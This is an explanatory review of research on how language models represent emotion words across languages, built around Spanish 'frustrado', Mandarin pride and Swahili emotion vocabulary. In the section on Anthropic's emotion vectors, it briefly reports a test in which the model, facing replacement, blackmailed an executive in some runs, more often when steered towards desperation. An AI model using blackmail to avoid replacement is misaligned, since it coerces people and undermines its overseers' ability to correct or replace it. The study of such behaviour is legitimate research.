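Results from research on individual neurons are more mixed. A neuron here is one number in a layer that changes with the input. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) trained XLM-R, the model from Havaldar's study, to label English sentences with one of six categories, including joy, love and anger. They then ran it on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovene.

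About 15% of the neurons that responded to emotion did so in all four languages, and 35% did so in only one. Shared neurons were common for fear and joy but less common for love, which fits the unusual links "love" has in some language families. Only 13 neurons were specific to Slovene, compared with 98 for Japanese and 111 for Arabic.

We can't conclude from this that the model has a separate Arabic concept of anger. The model was worst at labelling Arabic, with an F1 score of 0.35 compared with 0.42 to 0.44 for the other three languages. (F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Some of the Arabic-only neurons may therefore reflect the model's difficulty with Arabic. Singh and colleagues also didn't switch any neurons off to see whether the model needed them.

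Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, intervened in four models that take speech as input, using recordings in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin, Amharic and Urdu. For eight of the languages, they picked out the 0.5% of neurons that best distinguished each emotion. The sets for different languages had little overlap, and using more than about 50 recordings per language didn't help to find neurons that worked in other languages.

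Pooling evidence from several languages to choose neurons did help. Switching off the chosen neurons made a model worse at recognising the corresponding emotion, and amplifying them made it better, including in four languages not used to choose them. In most cases these neurons matched or beat the best set chosen from any single language.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the emotion-related activity in the top neurons was the same in every language. The share ranged from 30% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni to 59% in MiniCPM-o. The rest depended on the language or on the recordings, and the two effects can't be separated because each language came from a different dataset (the English clips are from podcasts). The models heard tone of voice as well as words, so the results are weak evidence of how they would handle "frustrado" in writing. But they show that emotion directions can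 transfer between languages even when a large part of the activity doesn't.

### Labelling Chinese emotions with English vectors

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence of transfer between languages. A function vector captures what a model picks up from worked examples. If a prompt contains five sentences with their correct emotion labels, certain attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) carry a summary of the task. Researchers average the output of those heads over many such prompts, then add the average to the model when its prompt contains no examples.

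Xue and colleagues took vectors from 20 heads, using examples in one language at a time, and tested them on sentences in five languages. People had marked each sentence with any of six emotions: joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. These are the F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the emotions and multiplied by 100:

| Source of the vectors | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
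|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English examples | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| Examples in the same language | 53.7 | 41.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 | 74.5 |

English vectors raised the Chinese score from 18.4 to 44.2, about as much as Chinese vectors did. But English had no special role here, since German, Spanish and Russian vectors raised the Chinese score to between 43.3 and 43.9, and Spanish vectors gave the best score on English. Schut and colleagues did find an advantage for English, perhaps because their vectors carried a particular topic, while these carry instructions for a task.

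The vectors may contain very little information about emotion. In a second test, the team added irrelevant options, such as colours and countries, to the list of possible labels. Without a vector the Chinese score was 0, and with one it rose to as much as 42.7. The vector evidently makes the model answer with an emotion, but the information about which emotion a Chinese sentence expresses may already have been in the model. In the tests without examples, the researchers also scored only the first token of the answer, so a model that began with anything other than a label would lose points even if it had interpreted the sentence correctly. Some of the jump from 18.4 to 44.2 could therefore come from better formatting.

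### Anthropic's 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a much larger set of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that their employer, Anthropic, has since replaced. They listed 171 English emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories per word about a character who feels that emotion. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, posture, speech and thoughts.

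The researchers averaged the model's vectors over all the stories for an emotion, starting from the 50th token, by which point the feeling should be clear. They then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions:

v(frustrated) = average over "frustrated" stories − average over all emotions

Finally, they removed the main directions along which the model's vectors vary in neutral conversations, since these have nothing to do with emotion.

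The vectors differ most along a direction that correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, and next most along one that correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, two dimensions psychologists use to describe emotion. The vectors also affect the model's behaviour. In one test, the model played an assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%.

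In the main text, the team reports no test of the vectors in another language, and the word list, story topics and test conversations are all in English. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the "surprised" vector, one of the five tokens it promoted most was the Chinese character 震, which means to shake or shock. This is slight evidence that "surprised" shares a direction with Chinese words for shock, but it doesn't show whether the direction fits what Chinese speakers mean by those words.

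The method also depends on English in two ways. The model generates what a "frustrated" character does, so the stories reflect how it uses the English word. Each vector measures how one emotion differs from the average for a list of English emotion words, so a Spanish list would change every vector. When the team sorted the vectors into ten groups, frustration was in the same group as anger and hostility. That grouping is right for the English word, judging by Soriano and Ogarkova's ratings, but it would be wrong for the Spanish "frustración".

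The choice of stories also affects the results. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on two small open models, Apertus and Gemma 4. Each model wrote a set of stories, and the researchers ran both models on both sets. Valence appeared every time, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. Arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. With Apertus's stories, the correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model, but with Gemma 4's it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma 4. If two sets of stories for the same English words can produce such different results, a difference between vectors from English and Spanish stories might come from the stories rather than the languages.

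### Why transfer doesn't settle the question

Successful transfer shows that a direction from one language has a similar effect in another, but not that the emotion category is the same in both. Suppose steering with an English "frustrated" vector makes a model write "frustrado" in Spanish. This would count as a success under the rule Schut and colleagues used, because the target word appears. But the model would pass whether or not it distinguished the meaning of "frustrado" from that of "frustrated".

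Tests with a fixed list of labels have a similar limitation. If people can choose only from joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust, their labels don't record any distinction that a language makes within one of these categories. A model that confuses two Chinese words for different kinds of sadness is still marked correct if it labels both as sadness.

A boundary between two of the labels can show up, but only as a few extra mistakes. Suppose a Spanish test has 100 sad sentences and 100 angry ones, and a model has an F1 of 60 on each, finding 60 of the 100 and wrongly adding 40 others. Five of the sad sentences it gets right contain "frustrado". If the model instead treated the word as English speakers use "frustrated", it would label those five as angry:

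F1 for sadness = 2 × 55 / (2 × 55 + 40 + 45) = 56.4

F1 for anger = 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 45 + 40) = 58.5

The two scores fall by a combined 5.1 points, which lowers the average over six emotions by less than one point. In the function-vector study, Spanish scores varied by 1.0 to 1.8 points between repeated runs with the same type of vector. A model could therefore get every "frustrado" wrong, and the drop in its average score would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

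### A test that could find a difference

A better test would start with a pair of words that speakers have already confirmed differ in meaning. "Frustrated" and "frustrado" are good candidates. English, Spanish, French and German speakers would each write about times when they felt what their word describes, without using the word. Researchers would then extract a direction from each language's texts, as Anthropic did. They should also split the English texts in half and extract a direction from each half, to see how much two directions differ when the language is the same.

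The next step is to separate what the Spanish direction shares with English from what it doesn't. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) does something similar for metaphors and other figures of speech. For each language, it steers with the average direction from the other languages, and separately with the part of the language's own direction that remains after removing its overlap with that average. It finds that the languages share components that are effective for steering. For Spanish frustration, with direction s, and its English counterpart e, the remainder would be:

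r = s − [(s · e) / (e · e)] e

Researchers would add r to the model's activations while it writes in Spanish about someone who has missed a promotion. Spanish speakers would then rate each character on features that Soriano and Ogarkova used, without knowing which stories had been steered. If the model represents the Spanish category, r should make the character weaker, more slumped and more withdrawn. If r is only noise, the ratings shouldn't change in any consistent way. French and German would provide a check. Their words resemble the Spanish one, so their directions should be closer to the Spanish direction than to the English one.

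This would show that the model can represent the difference, but not that it uses the difference when it replies. To test that, researchers would remove r from the model's activations while it processes a message from a Spanish-speaking user who is "frustrado". If the reply then becomes more suitable for an angry person, the model had been relying on the Spanish meaning. If the reply doesn't change and already suited an angry person, that would be evidence of imposition. If it doesn't change but suits a discouraged person, the model must be getting the Spanish meaning from somewhere else, perhaps the rest of the message.

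Steering could also locate the boundary itself. Starting from a neutral story about a setback, researchers could push the model gradually from anger to sadness:

h ← h + γ[(1 − t) · v(anger) + t · v(sadness)]

At each value of t from 0 to 1, researchers would have the model name the character's feeling in English and in Spanish. English and Spanish speakers would also name the feeling in stories the model wrote at the same values of t. English speakers should use "frustrated" mostly near the anger end, and Spanish speakers should use "frustrado" further towards sadness. If the model switched words at the same point in both languages but people did not, it would be using the English boundary for Spanish.

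No published study seems to have done any of this for emotion words. This work requires access to a model's layers, so academics could do it on open models such as Llama and Gemma but would need Anthropic's help to do it on Claude.

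## Emotion-word networks in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin

Ries and colleagues examined how three open models internally represent emotion words, including the Spanish "frustrado". Their study comes closer than any other to checking models' internal representations against comparative linguistics. They conclude that the models relate emotion words to one another in ways that suit each language. The evidence is fairly good for "frustrado" and weaker for the rest of what they tested. Nobody has yet steered a model with a Spanish "frustrado" direction.

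The models are Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, Ministral-3-8B from the French company Mistral, and Gemma-3-12B from Google. The team used base versions, which continue text and have not been trained as chatbots. The team expected Qwen to be strongest in Mandarin, and Ministral in French and Spanish.

### From "I feel" to a network

The words come from MOSAIC-EMO, a collection of personal stories from Reddit, YouTube and other sites in which writers name their own feelings. Each word is included because someone wrote it after the equivalent of "I feel", not because it translates a word on an English list.

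*MASIVE* (Deas, Turcan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier collection from the same group at Columbia University, shows how researchers can find such words. The team searched Reddit for phrases like "I feel happy and", starting with adjectives for Ekman's six basic emotions. They kept any adjective that followed the "and", searched again with the new words, and repeated this for four rounds. This produced about 1,600 English terms, including "underwhelmed" and "disconnected", which appear on no list of basic emotions, and about 1,000 Spanish terms. The Spanish search also began with translations of Ekman's six, but could then find words with no English counterpart.

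The method picks up some non-emotion words. When native speakers checked a sample, they judged that 88% of the English terms described a feeling, but only 72% of the Spanish ones did. If MOSAIC-EMO has a similar problem, its Spanish network contains more non-emotion words than its English one.

Ries and colleagues took the 200 most common terms in each language and up to 20 passages for each term, or about 4,000 passages per language. They cut each passage to the sentence containing the term and the sentences on either side, then averaged over the passages to get one vector per layer for each term. Each language has 19,900 pairs of terms, and the strength of the link between two terms is the cosine similarity of their vectors.

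To find groups of related words, the team used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for a division with a high modularity, Q:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m]

The sum covers pairs of words i and j in the same cluster. Aᵢⱼ is the strength of their link, kᵢ is the total strength of word i's links, and m is the total link strength in the network. The subtracted term is the strength we would expect if the links were distributed at random, so Q is high when words in the same cluster are more strongly linked than expected by chance. The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster, moves each word to the neighbouring cluster that raises Q most, then treats each cluster as a single word and repeats. Researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

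In Qwen's 18th layer, about halfway through the model, this produced separate clusters of pleasant and unpleasant words in all four languages. That is reassuring about the method, but a division by valence can't rule out that the model imposes English emotion categories on the other languages.

### Do the words follow their language families?

A more informative test uses the clusters that Jackson and colleagues derived from words with shared meanings. Ries and colleagues matched their terms to the 24 concepts in those networks, so "angry", "annoyed", "furious", "irritated" and "pissed" all became "anger". For each language, they then calculated:

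D = mean similarity of words whose concepts share a cluster − mean similarity of words whose concepts do not

They did this first with the clusters for Indo-European languages, then with those for Sino-Tibetan languages, the family that includes Mandarin. English, French and Spanish words followed the Indo-European clusters more closely, relative to the Sino-Tibetan ones, than Mandarin words did. The team shuffled the cluster labels to see how often this would happen by chance, and got p-values of 0.011 for Qwen and Gemma and 0.031 for Ministral.

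If the Mandarin words simply had the arrangement of their English translations, there should be no such difference. So the result counts against a complete collapse into English categories. But it doesn't show that the models have learned the Mandarin arrangement, as these invented values of D illustrate:

| | Indo-European clusters | Sino-Tibetan clusters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European languages | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
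| Mandarin, if it follows its family | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Mandarin, if the model represents it poorly | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Mandarin differs from the European languages in both cases, but in the last row only because its words have no clear arrangement. The p-values don't distinguish the two cases. The difference appeared in Qwen, which was probably trained on the most Mandarin, so poor representation of Mandarin is a less likely explanation.

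The test also can't distinguish Spanish from English, because both belong to the same family. Nor do the 24 concepts include frustration.

### "Frustrado" and its neighbours

For that, the team listed the five words closest to "frustrated" and its counterparts. In Qwen they are:

| "frustrated" | French "frustré" | Spanish "frustrado" |
|---|---|---|
| annoyed (0.74) | vexé, offended (0.54) | desanimado, discouraged (0.64) |
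| irritated (0.72) | énervé, irritated (0.51) | desesperado, desperate (0.60) |
| upset (0.63) | déçue, disappointed (0.49) | angustiado, distressed (0.58) |
| angry (0.63) | désemparé, helpless (0.49) | molesto, annoyed (0.56) |
| furious (0.62) | furieux, furious (0.49) | decepcionado, disappointed (0.56) |

The other two models give similar lists. In all three models, "angry" is among the five nearest words to "frustrated", while "frustrado" is close to words for being discouraged, desperate and distressed. Soriano and Ogarkova found the same difference among speakers, and a model that treated "frustrado" as "frustrated" would not show it.

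A missing anger word can't explain the Spanish result, because the word list includes "enojado" (angry) and the models placed it further from "frustrado". A shared word ending can't explain it either, since "enojado" also ends in "-ado", like "frustrado" and most of its neighbours.

Ries and colleagues group French with Spanish, but the French neighbours are more mixed. If we count only words that plainly mean anger or annoyance, leaving out "upset" and "vexé" as ambiguous, English has three or four among its five neighbours, depending on the model. French has two in every model and Spanish has one. The speakers' ratings follow the same order, with the correlation of 0.59 between French "frustration" and "colère" (anger) falling between the English and Spanish figures. This agreement is encouraging, but five neighbours per word are too few to measure a difference of degree.

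The models could have learned all this from ordinary word use. Soriano and Ogarkova also consulted an automatic thesaurus, which finds near-synonyms by comparing how people use words in collections of more than 10 billion words per language. The closest synonym of English "frustration" was "anger". The five closest synonyms of its equivalents in Spanish, French and German included no anger words and came from the sadness and fear families instead. In news text, anger was the only emotion that stood out among the words that most often appeared with "frustration", while the equivalents in the other languages also appeared with other emotions. A model trained to predict text should learn such patterns if its training data includes enough Spanish.

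It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the word "frustrado" and how much from the passages around it. These models process text from left to right, so a word's vector contains information from everything before it. If someone has just described giving up on a job search, the vector for the next feeling they name may lie near "discouraged", whatever the model has learned about the word they use. One could test this by putting "frustrado" into passages written for "enojado", or into sentences with no story, and seeing whether its neighbours change. The source of the information may not matter much when a user explains what happened, but it matters more when they write only "estoy frustrado".

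### Pride is a weaker case

In an appendix, Ries and colleagues do the same for English "proud" and Mandarin "zìháo" (自豪). They expected the Mandarin word to have more negative neighbours, citing research in which Western speakers see pride more positively than Asian speakers do. They report that the Mandarin word's neighbours in every model include negative words, such as "ashamed" and "guilty", while the English word's neighbours are almost all positive.

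The paper's own lists support this claim for only one model, Gemma, where the neighbours of "zìháo" include "ashamed" and "guilty" and those of "proud" are all positive. In Ministral, "ashamed" appears once in each language, and it is closer to the English word (0.59) than to the Mandarin one (0.48). In Qwen, which should be the best model at Mandarin, four of the five Mandarin neighbours mean gratified, honoured, glad and satisfied. The fifth, "jiāo'ào" (骄傲), can mean either "proud" or "arrogant", so it isn't clearly negative.

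The human evidence is weak too. The research they cite, *The meaning of pride across cultures* by van Osch, Breugelmans and colleagues, found only limited variation, mostly in how people express pride and less in how they experience it. *Individual Pride and Collective Pride*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), compared Chinese and American news and blogs. The American texts contained relatively more individual pride, and the Chinese texts more relational pride. National pride was more common in Chinese news than in American news, but more common in American blogs than in Chinese blogs. None of this predicts that a Chinese word for pride should be near "guilty". The difference between news and blogs does suggest that the type of text matters, and Ries and colleagues used personal stories from the internet, which are closer to blogs than to news.

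The choice of word may affect the results as much as the choice of model. Starting from "jiāo'ào", which can also mean "arrogant", instead of "zìháo" might have produced more negative neighbours and made Mandarin pride look more different from English pride.

### Words that translate each other

Ries and colleagues also put all 800 words into a single network. At first the clusters largely followed language, because a Spanish word's vector resembles those of other Spanish words whatever they mean. To remove this effect, the team used a regression to predict each pair's similarity from language alone, and kept only the residuals.

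Suppose "frustrado" has a similarity of 0.60 with "enojado" and 0.40 with "frustrated". If Spanish words have an average similarity of 0.45 with one another, and Spanish and English words one of 0.15, the leftovers are:

"frustrado" and "enojado": 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15

"frustrado" and "frustrated": 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25

With these invented numbers, the English word becomes the closer of the two. The correction subtracts the same amount from every Spanish pair, so it doesn't change which Spanish words are nearest to "frustrado".

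After the correction removed the effect of language, words with the same meaning clustered together. "Happy" and "grateful" shared a cluster with their counterparts in the other three languages. In the middle third of the layers, 61% to 81% of translation pairs fell in the same cluster, against 16% to 21% expected by chance. Before the correction, the figure was 13% to 27%, against 5% to 10% by chance. So the models already had some alignment between languages, and the correction made it much easier to see.

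Ries and colleagues take the high percentage of translation pairs in the same cluster as evidence that models encode language-specific relationships between emotion words, but it is better evidence that models don't. If a model had replaced the whole Spanish arrangement with a copy of the English one, nearly all translation pairs would fall in the same cluster, and the percentage would be even higher.

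The clusters are also too broad to show that the models impose English categories. A 16% to 21% chance that two random words share a cluster corresponds to only five or six clusters of equal size, with roughly 130 to 170 words in each. One of Qwen's clusters contains "angry", "frustrated" and "sad" together with "enojado", "frustrado" and "triste", so "frustrated" and "frustrado" share a cluster even though "frustrated" is closer to anger and "frustrado" to discouragement. The same cluster contains Mandarin "jǔsàng" (dejected), the word Havaldar's team got when they translated "frustrated".

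The definition of a translation pair adds to the agreement. Two words count as a pair if the model itself translates both into the same English word. A model is likely to give the same translation to words it represents alike, so some of these pairs would share a cluster almost automatically. A list of pairs from bilingual speakers would remove this circularity.

The 19% to 39% of pairs that ended up in different clusters could include both real differences between languages and errors by the algorithm, which has to put every word in exactly one cluster. Counting how often the algorithm separates close English synonyms such as "annoyed" and "irritated" would show how common such errors are.

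So the network supports the claim that languages share a space, and the neighbours of "frustrado" count against the claim that this space has only English categories. Why the languages share so much is a separate question. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found similarly arranged emotions in models with different designs and considers three explanations. Predicting text may lead any model to the same arrangement, the models may have inherited it from overlapping training data, or it may reflect how English expresses emotion. Neither the paper's data nor agreement among Qwen, Ministral and Gemma can distinguish between these explanations.

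### Measuring how easily valence can be read

The last experiment tests valence and arousal with probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses ELMo, an early language model, to show how far memorising can inflate a probe's accuracy. Voita and Titov trained one probe to identify parts of speech and another to predict labels they had assigned to words at random. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe for random labels was more accurate, at 96.3% compared with 93.7%.

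Their solution is to measure compression instead of accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the model's vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible:

1. The sender transmits the first small block of labels without any compression.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. The better the predictions, the fewer bits this takes.
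4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end.

If there are K possible labels and the first block contains t of them, the total is:

L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

A probe that finds a clear pattern early can encode nearly all the data in fewer bits than one that has to keep memorising new examples. On ELMo's lowest layer, the real labels took 173 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 302, even though accuracy was higher on the random ones.

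Because valence is numeric, Ries and colleagues probed it with linear regression and measured compression in bits per example. All three models compressed valence more than arousal in every language. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found a similar imbalance with a different method. Its emotion vectors differed most along a direction that correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while arousal was spread across several directions along which the vectors differed less.

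For each language other than English, the team then compared two sets of labels for the same vectors. One set came from a lexicon in that language. For the other, they had the model translate each emotion word into English, and averaged the English ratings of its top translations. If C is the compression, xx the other language and xx→en the same language with English-derived labels, the recovery score is:

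recovery = (C(xx→en) − C(xx)) / (C(en) − C(xx))

Suppose the English probe achieves 0.50 bits per example, the Spanish one 0.30 with Spanish ratings, and 0.36 with English-derived ones:

(0.36 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%

The English labels closed 30% of the gap between Spanish and English, which gives a score of 30%. If they had instead lowered compression to 0.24, the score would have been −30%.

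If compression is the number of bits saved by using the vectors, and the errors follow a normal distribution, saving b bits per example means explaining roughly 1 − 2^(−2b) of the variation in the ratings. In this invented example, that is 50% for the English probe, 34% for the Spanish one, and 39% with English-derived labels, so a recovery of 30% can reflect a modest improvement. The recovery score is also unstable when the two languages start with similar compression. If Spanish had begun at 0.48, a gain of only 0.01 would have counted as a 50% recovery.

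### English ratings fit French and Spanish, but not Mandarin

English-derived labels improved compression for French and Spanish. For Mandarin, they made almost no difference in Ministral, worsened compression in Gemma's early and middle layers, and generally worsened it in Qwen. Ries and colleagues take the French and Spanish results as a sign that English-centred valence is easier to read from the vectors than those speakers' own judgments.

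The French half of that claim has little support because French speakers didn't rate the French words. The ratings come from Buechel, Rücker and Hahn (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages*. They took about 14,000 English words that people had rated, translated them into French by machine, and gave each translation the English word's rating. Then they trained a model on French word embeddings to predict the copied ratings, and used its predictions for the final lexicon, which has about two million French entries. They compared their results with people's ratings in 12 languages, but not in French.

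The French comparison is between English ratings and what is probably a noisier version of English ratings. The English ratings should do better, but that wouldn't be evidence of how French speakers feel about the words. The French valence scores also vary very little, with a standard deviation of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 in English. Ries and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the French lexicon isn't fully based on native speakers, but they still report the French result alongside the Spanish one.

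It may be possible to get better French ratings. Dametto, Combs and colleagues (2025) compared how GPT-4o, two other models and people judged words in US English, French and German. The word set consists of social identities, behaviours, settings and modifiers, so someone would have to check how many of the 200 French emotion terms it includes.

The Spanish result is more credible because Spanish speakers did rate the words, but it could still have explanations that don't involve English categories. The English-derived labels average the ratings of several translations, which smooths out errors in any one of them, while each Spanish word has a single rating. The Spanish lexicon also includes only 80% of the Spanish terms, while the English one includes 98.5% of the English terms. If the English-derived labels covered more of the Spanish terms, the two probes may have been trained on different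 words.

Researchers could run the test in reverse by translating the English terms into Spanish, assigning each one Spanish speakers' ratings, and training the probe on the English vectors. If Spanish ratings were also harder to predict from the English vectors, part of the difference might lie in the ratings. If the English and Spanish vectors both matched English speakers better after researchers equalised coverage and averaging, the claim of an English-centred representation would be much stronger. Even then, the claim would be about valence, which reveals little about how "frustrated" differs from "frustrado".

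Mandarin is the best evidence here against a general English bias. Poor translation could explain why English labels didn't help in Ministral, where valence was also compressed less in Mandarin than in any other language. That explanation is less convincing for Qwen, which should translate Mandarin well. The simplest explanation is that Qwen learned how pleasant Chinese words are from Chinese text. This fits the evidence from middle layers that the mix of training languages affects how much a model relies on English.

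### Easy languages and small models

All four languages have large amounts of text online, so the study can't show what happens when a model has seen little of a language. If "frustrado" keeps its Spanish neighbours because the models were trained on billions of Spanish words, emotion words in a language with a thousandth as much text may not keep theirs. The Spanish data also mixes countries. "Enojado" is the usual word for "angry" in Mexico, but people in Spain more often say "enfadado". In their 2024 collection, Deas and Turcan's team set aside 59 regional terms for separate testing, while Ries and colleagues treat Spanish as one language.

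The models are also small next to the ones behind major chatbots, and size may affect how finely they divide emotions. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) gave Llama models a description of a situation followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probabilities of 135 emotion words as the next word. It used these probabilities to build trees of broad and narrow emotions, which were more detailed for larger models. Larger models might therefore make more of the distinctions between one language's emotion words and another's. But the test measured the trees' detail, and a detailed tree could still follow English categories.

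A model may place an emotion word well in the network and still use it poorly. In 2026, Deas and colleagues tested whether models could supply the right English or Spanish emotion term for a text, write a text that expresses a given term, and tell whether a term names a feeling. Success on one task didn't necessarily predict success on another, so a model that correctly classifies "desanimado" as a feeling may still write an unconvincing story about someone who is "desanimado".

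This may help to explain why Ries and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion than Kwon's team. Kwon's team asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to compare Korean words on a numerical scale with no context, while Ries and colleagues had Qwen, Ministral and Gemma process Spanish words in stories by the people who had the feelings. The studies also used different models and languages, so we can't tell how much the task contributed. Kwon's rating test would be easy to run on chat versions of Qwen, Ministral and Gemma with "frustrado", "desanimado" and "enojado". It would show whether a model that places "frustrado" near discouragement in its vectors also rates the two as similar.

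## Swahili emotion words: what speakers distinguish and what models have been tested on

Swahili is a harder test for a model than English, Spanish, French or Mandarin. In *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*, Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi (2025) report that Swahili has over 200 million speakers, but that training data severely underrepresents languages like it. This makes Swahili a good place to check whether models fall back on English categories in languages they had less training data for.

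Linguists have described several distinctions in Swahili that a model imposing English emotion categories would miss. Researchers have mostly tested whether models can sort Swahili texts into six categories with English names. No published study seems to have compared a model's use of Swahili emotion words with that of Swahili speakers.

### Four words for "emotion"

Swahili has no single equivalent for the word "emotion". In *The Terms for “Emotion” in Swahili*, Tramutoli (2019) asked 26 students at a secondary school in Dar es Salaam for equivalents and interviewed nine scholars at the city's university. Twelve students wrote "hisia", and six of them gave "mzuka" as a synonym. Three suggested "msisimko". Only one mentioned "mhemko", although an English-Swahili dictionary lists it first.

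| Word | Central meaning | What speakers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| hisia | feeling | hunger, cold, joy, grief, love |
| mzuka | spirit or ghost | sudden motivation, euphoria, worry, rage |
| mhemko | excitement | anger, sexual desire, nervous impatience |
| msisimko | thrill | the body's reaction to fear, cold or excitement |

"Hisia", a loanword from Arabic, is used much like English "feeling". It can also mean love in particular, so a woman who has no "hisia" for her husband doesn't love him.

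"Mzuka" is further from any English word. A student who says "nina mzuka wa kusoma" (I have the spirit to study) is suddenly motivated, and a dancer with "mzuka" has lost self-control in a way that excites the audience. The word can also describe someone in a rage. These states share a loss of control, which may be pleasant or unpleasant, so the word fits poorly in a model that separates emotion words mainly by valence, as Qwen did in Ries's study.

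The sample is small, and all the students came from one class. Students in rural Kenya might have given different words, especially since "mzuka" is partly slang.

### Hearing anger and seeing envy

The Swahili verb -sikia means both "hear" and "feel", as in "nasikia hasira" ("I feel angry"). The verb -ona means both "see" and "feel". These are colexifications, like Persian "ænduh", which means both "grief" and "regret", except that here the word with two meanings is the verb, not the name of the emotion.

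A third verb, -hisi, comes from Arabic and means "feel" or "sense". The people Tramutoli interviewed used it freely for hunger, heat and pain. They accepted "nahisi hasira" for anger but considered "nasikia hasira" more usual. For sadness they preferred "nina huzuni" (I am with sadness) or "nasikia huzuni". People also use -hisi for suspicions, such as a feeling that someone is a thief.

With "wivu" (envy), the choice of verb changes the emotion:

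- "Nahisi wivu" is mostly positive and close to admiration.
- "Naona wivu" and "nasikia wivu" are negative.

English speakers can also say "I'm so envious!" as a compliment, but they rely on tone and context to convey what Swahili speakers can convey with the verb.

This contrast is the neatest example in the Swahili research, but also one of the least well supported. Tramutoli bases it on an interview with one scholar. A dictionary supports the negative half, since its example for a form of -ona is someone who envies a friend's wealth. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of speakers whether they notice the difference.

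If Swahili speakers distinguish admiring from resentful "wivu", the word should not be studied on its own. Averaging its vectors over many passages, as Ries and colleagues did for other emotion words, would mix the two feelings into one vector that represents neither.

### Climbing anger and boiling blood

Swahili also has many set phrases for emotions, some of which Tramutoli collects in *Cultural metaphors of emotions in Swahili and Zulu*. For example, "alipandwa na hasira", literally "was climbed by anger", means that anger overcame someone. Speakers use the same verb when a spirit takes hold of a person's body, and a traditional healer from Zanzibar described a spirit climbing to a patient's head. Oketch and colleagues give this verb, "panda", as an example of an ambiguous word. It can mean "climb", "plant" or "board", so a model has to recognise the emotional sense among several others.

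Other phrases place emotions in organs and fluids:

| Swahili | Literal meaning | Emotional meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ana kinyongo | s/he has bile | s/he feels resentment |
| alinikata maini | s/he cut my liver | s/he made me suffer |
| kipande cha ini | a piece of my liver | my love |
| ana moyo mweupe | s/he has a white heart | s/he is generous |
| damu ilichemka | the blood boiled | I was afraid |

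The bile phrases probably go back to the ancient Greek theory of bodily humours, which reached Swahili speakers through Islamic culture. But Swahili phrases link the liver with suffering and love, whereas the theory links it with courage. The heart and the soul are the most common seats of emotion in Swahili, though the heart has no special place in the theory.

A model that works through English could misinterpret "damu ilichemka". The phrase literally means "my blood boiled", which expresses anger in English, but Tramutoli glosses the Swahili as meaning that the speaker was frightened. A chatbot that used the English meaning might suggest ways to calm down when the user wanted to know whether they were safe.

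Still, metaphors are weak evidence about emotion categories. A phrase about the liver shows how people talk about suffering, but not which situations they count as suffering. English speakers call people "phlegmatic" without believing anything about phlegm, and Swahili speakers likewise use the bile phrases without knowing where they come from.

There is much less evidence about the boundaries between Swahili emotion words. "Huzuni" normally translates as "sadness", but in Rabai, a related language of the Kenyan coast, its gloss is "sadness/anger". That might reflect one broad category, two separate senses, or a linguist's uncertainty. We can't tell from the gloss whether a Swahili speaker would ever use "huzuni" where an English speaker would say "angry". Finding out would require speakers' judgments, which the large Swahili datasets don't contain.

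### Six labels for Swahili

The main Swahili emotion dataset is part of *BRIGHTER*, a 28-language collection by Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025). It has 5,514 Swahili texts from social media and BBC news headlines. Three fluent speakers rated each text from 0 to 3 for anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise. They judged what most people would think the writer felt, and could choose several emotions or none.

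The labels come with definitions, which can introduce English categories before any model is trained. The guide defines anger as "expressions of frustration, irritation, or rage" and gives the example of someone complaining about slow internet. This definition fits English "frustration", which Soriano and Ogarkova found close to "angry". But the collection also includes Latin American Spanish, and an annotator who followed the guide would mark "estoy frustrado" as anger even if the writer was discouraged. A model trained on those labels would learn the English boundary and score higher as a result.

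We don't know how closely annotators followed the definitions, though the team clarified the instructions after pilot rounds. For Algerian Arabic, they explained that bitterness or jealousy might involve both anger and sadness. This keeps such texts in the data, but a text expressing jealousy can get the same two labels as one expressing anger and sadness without jealousy.

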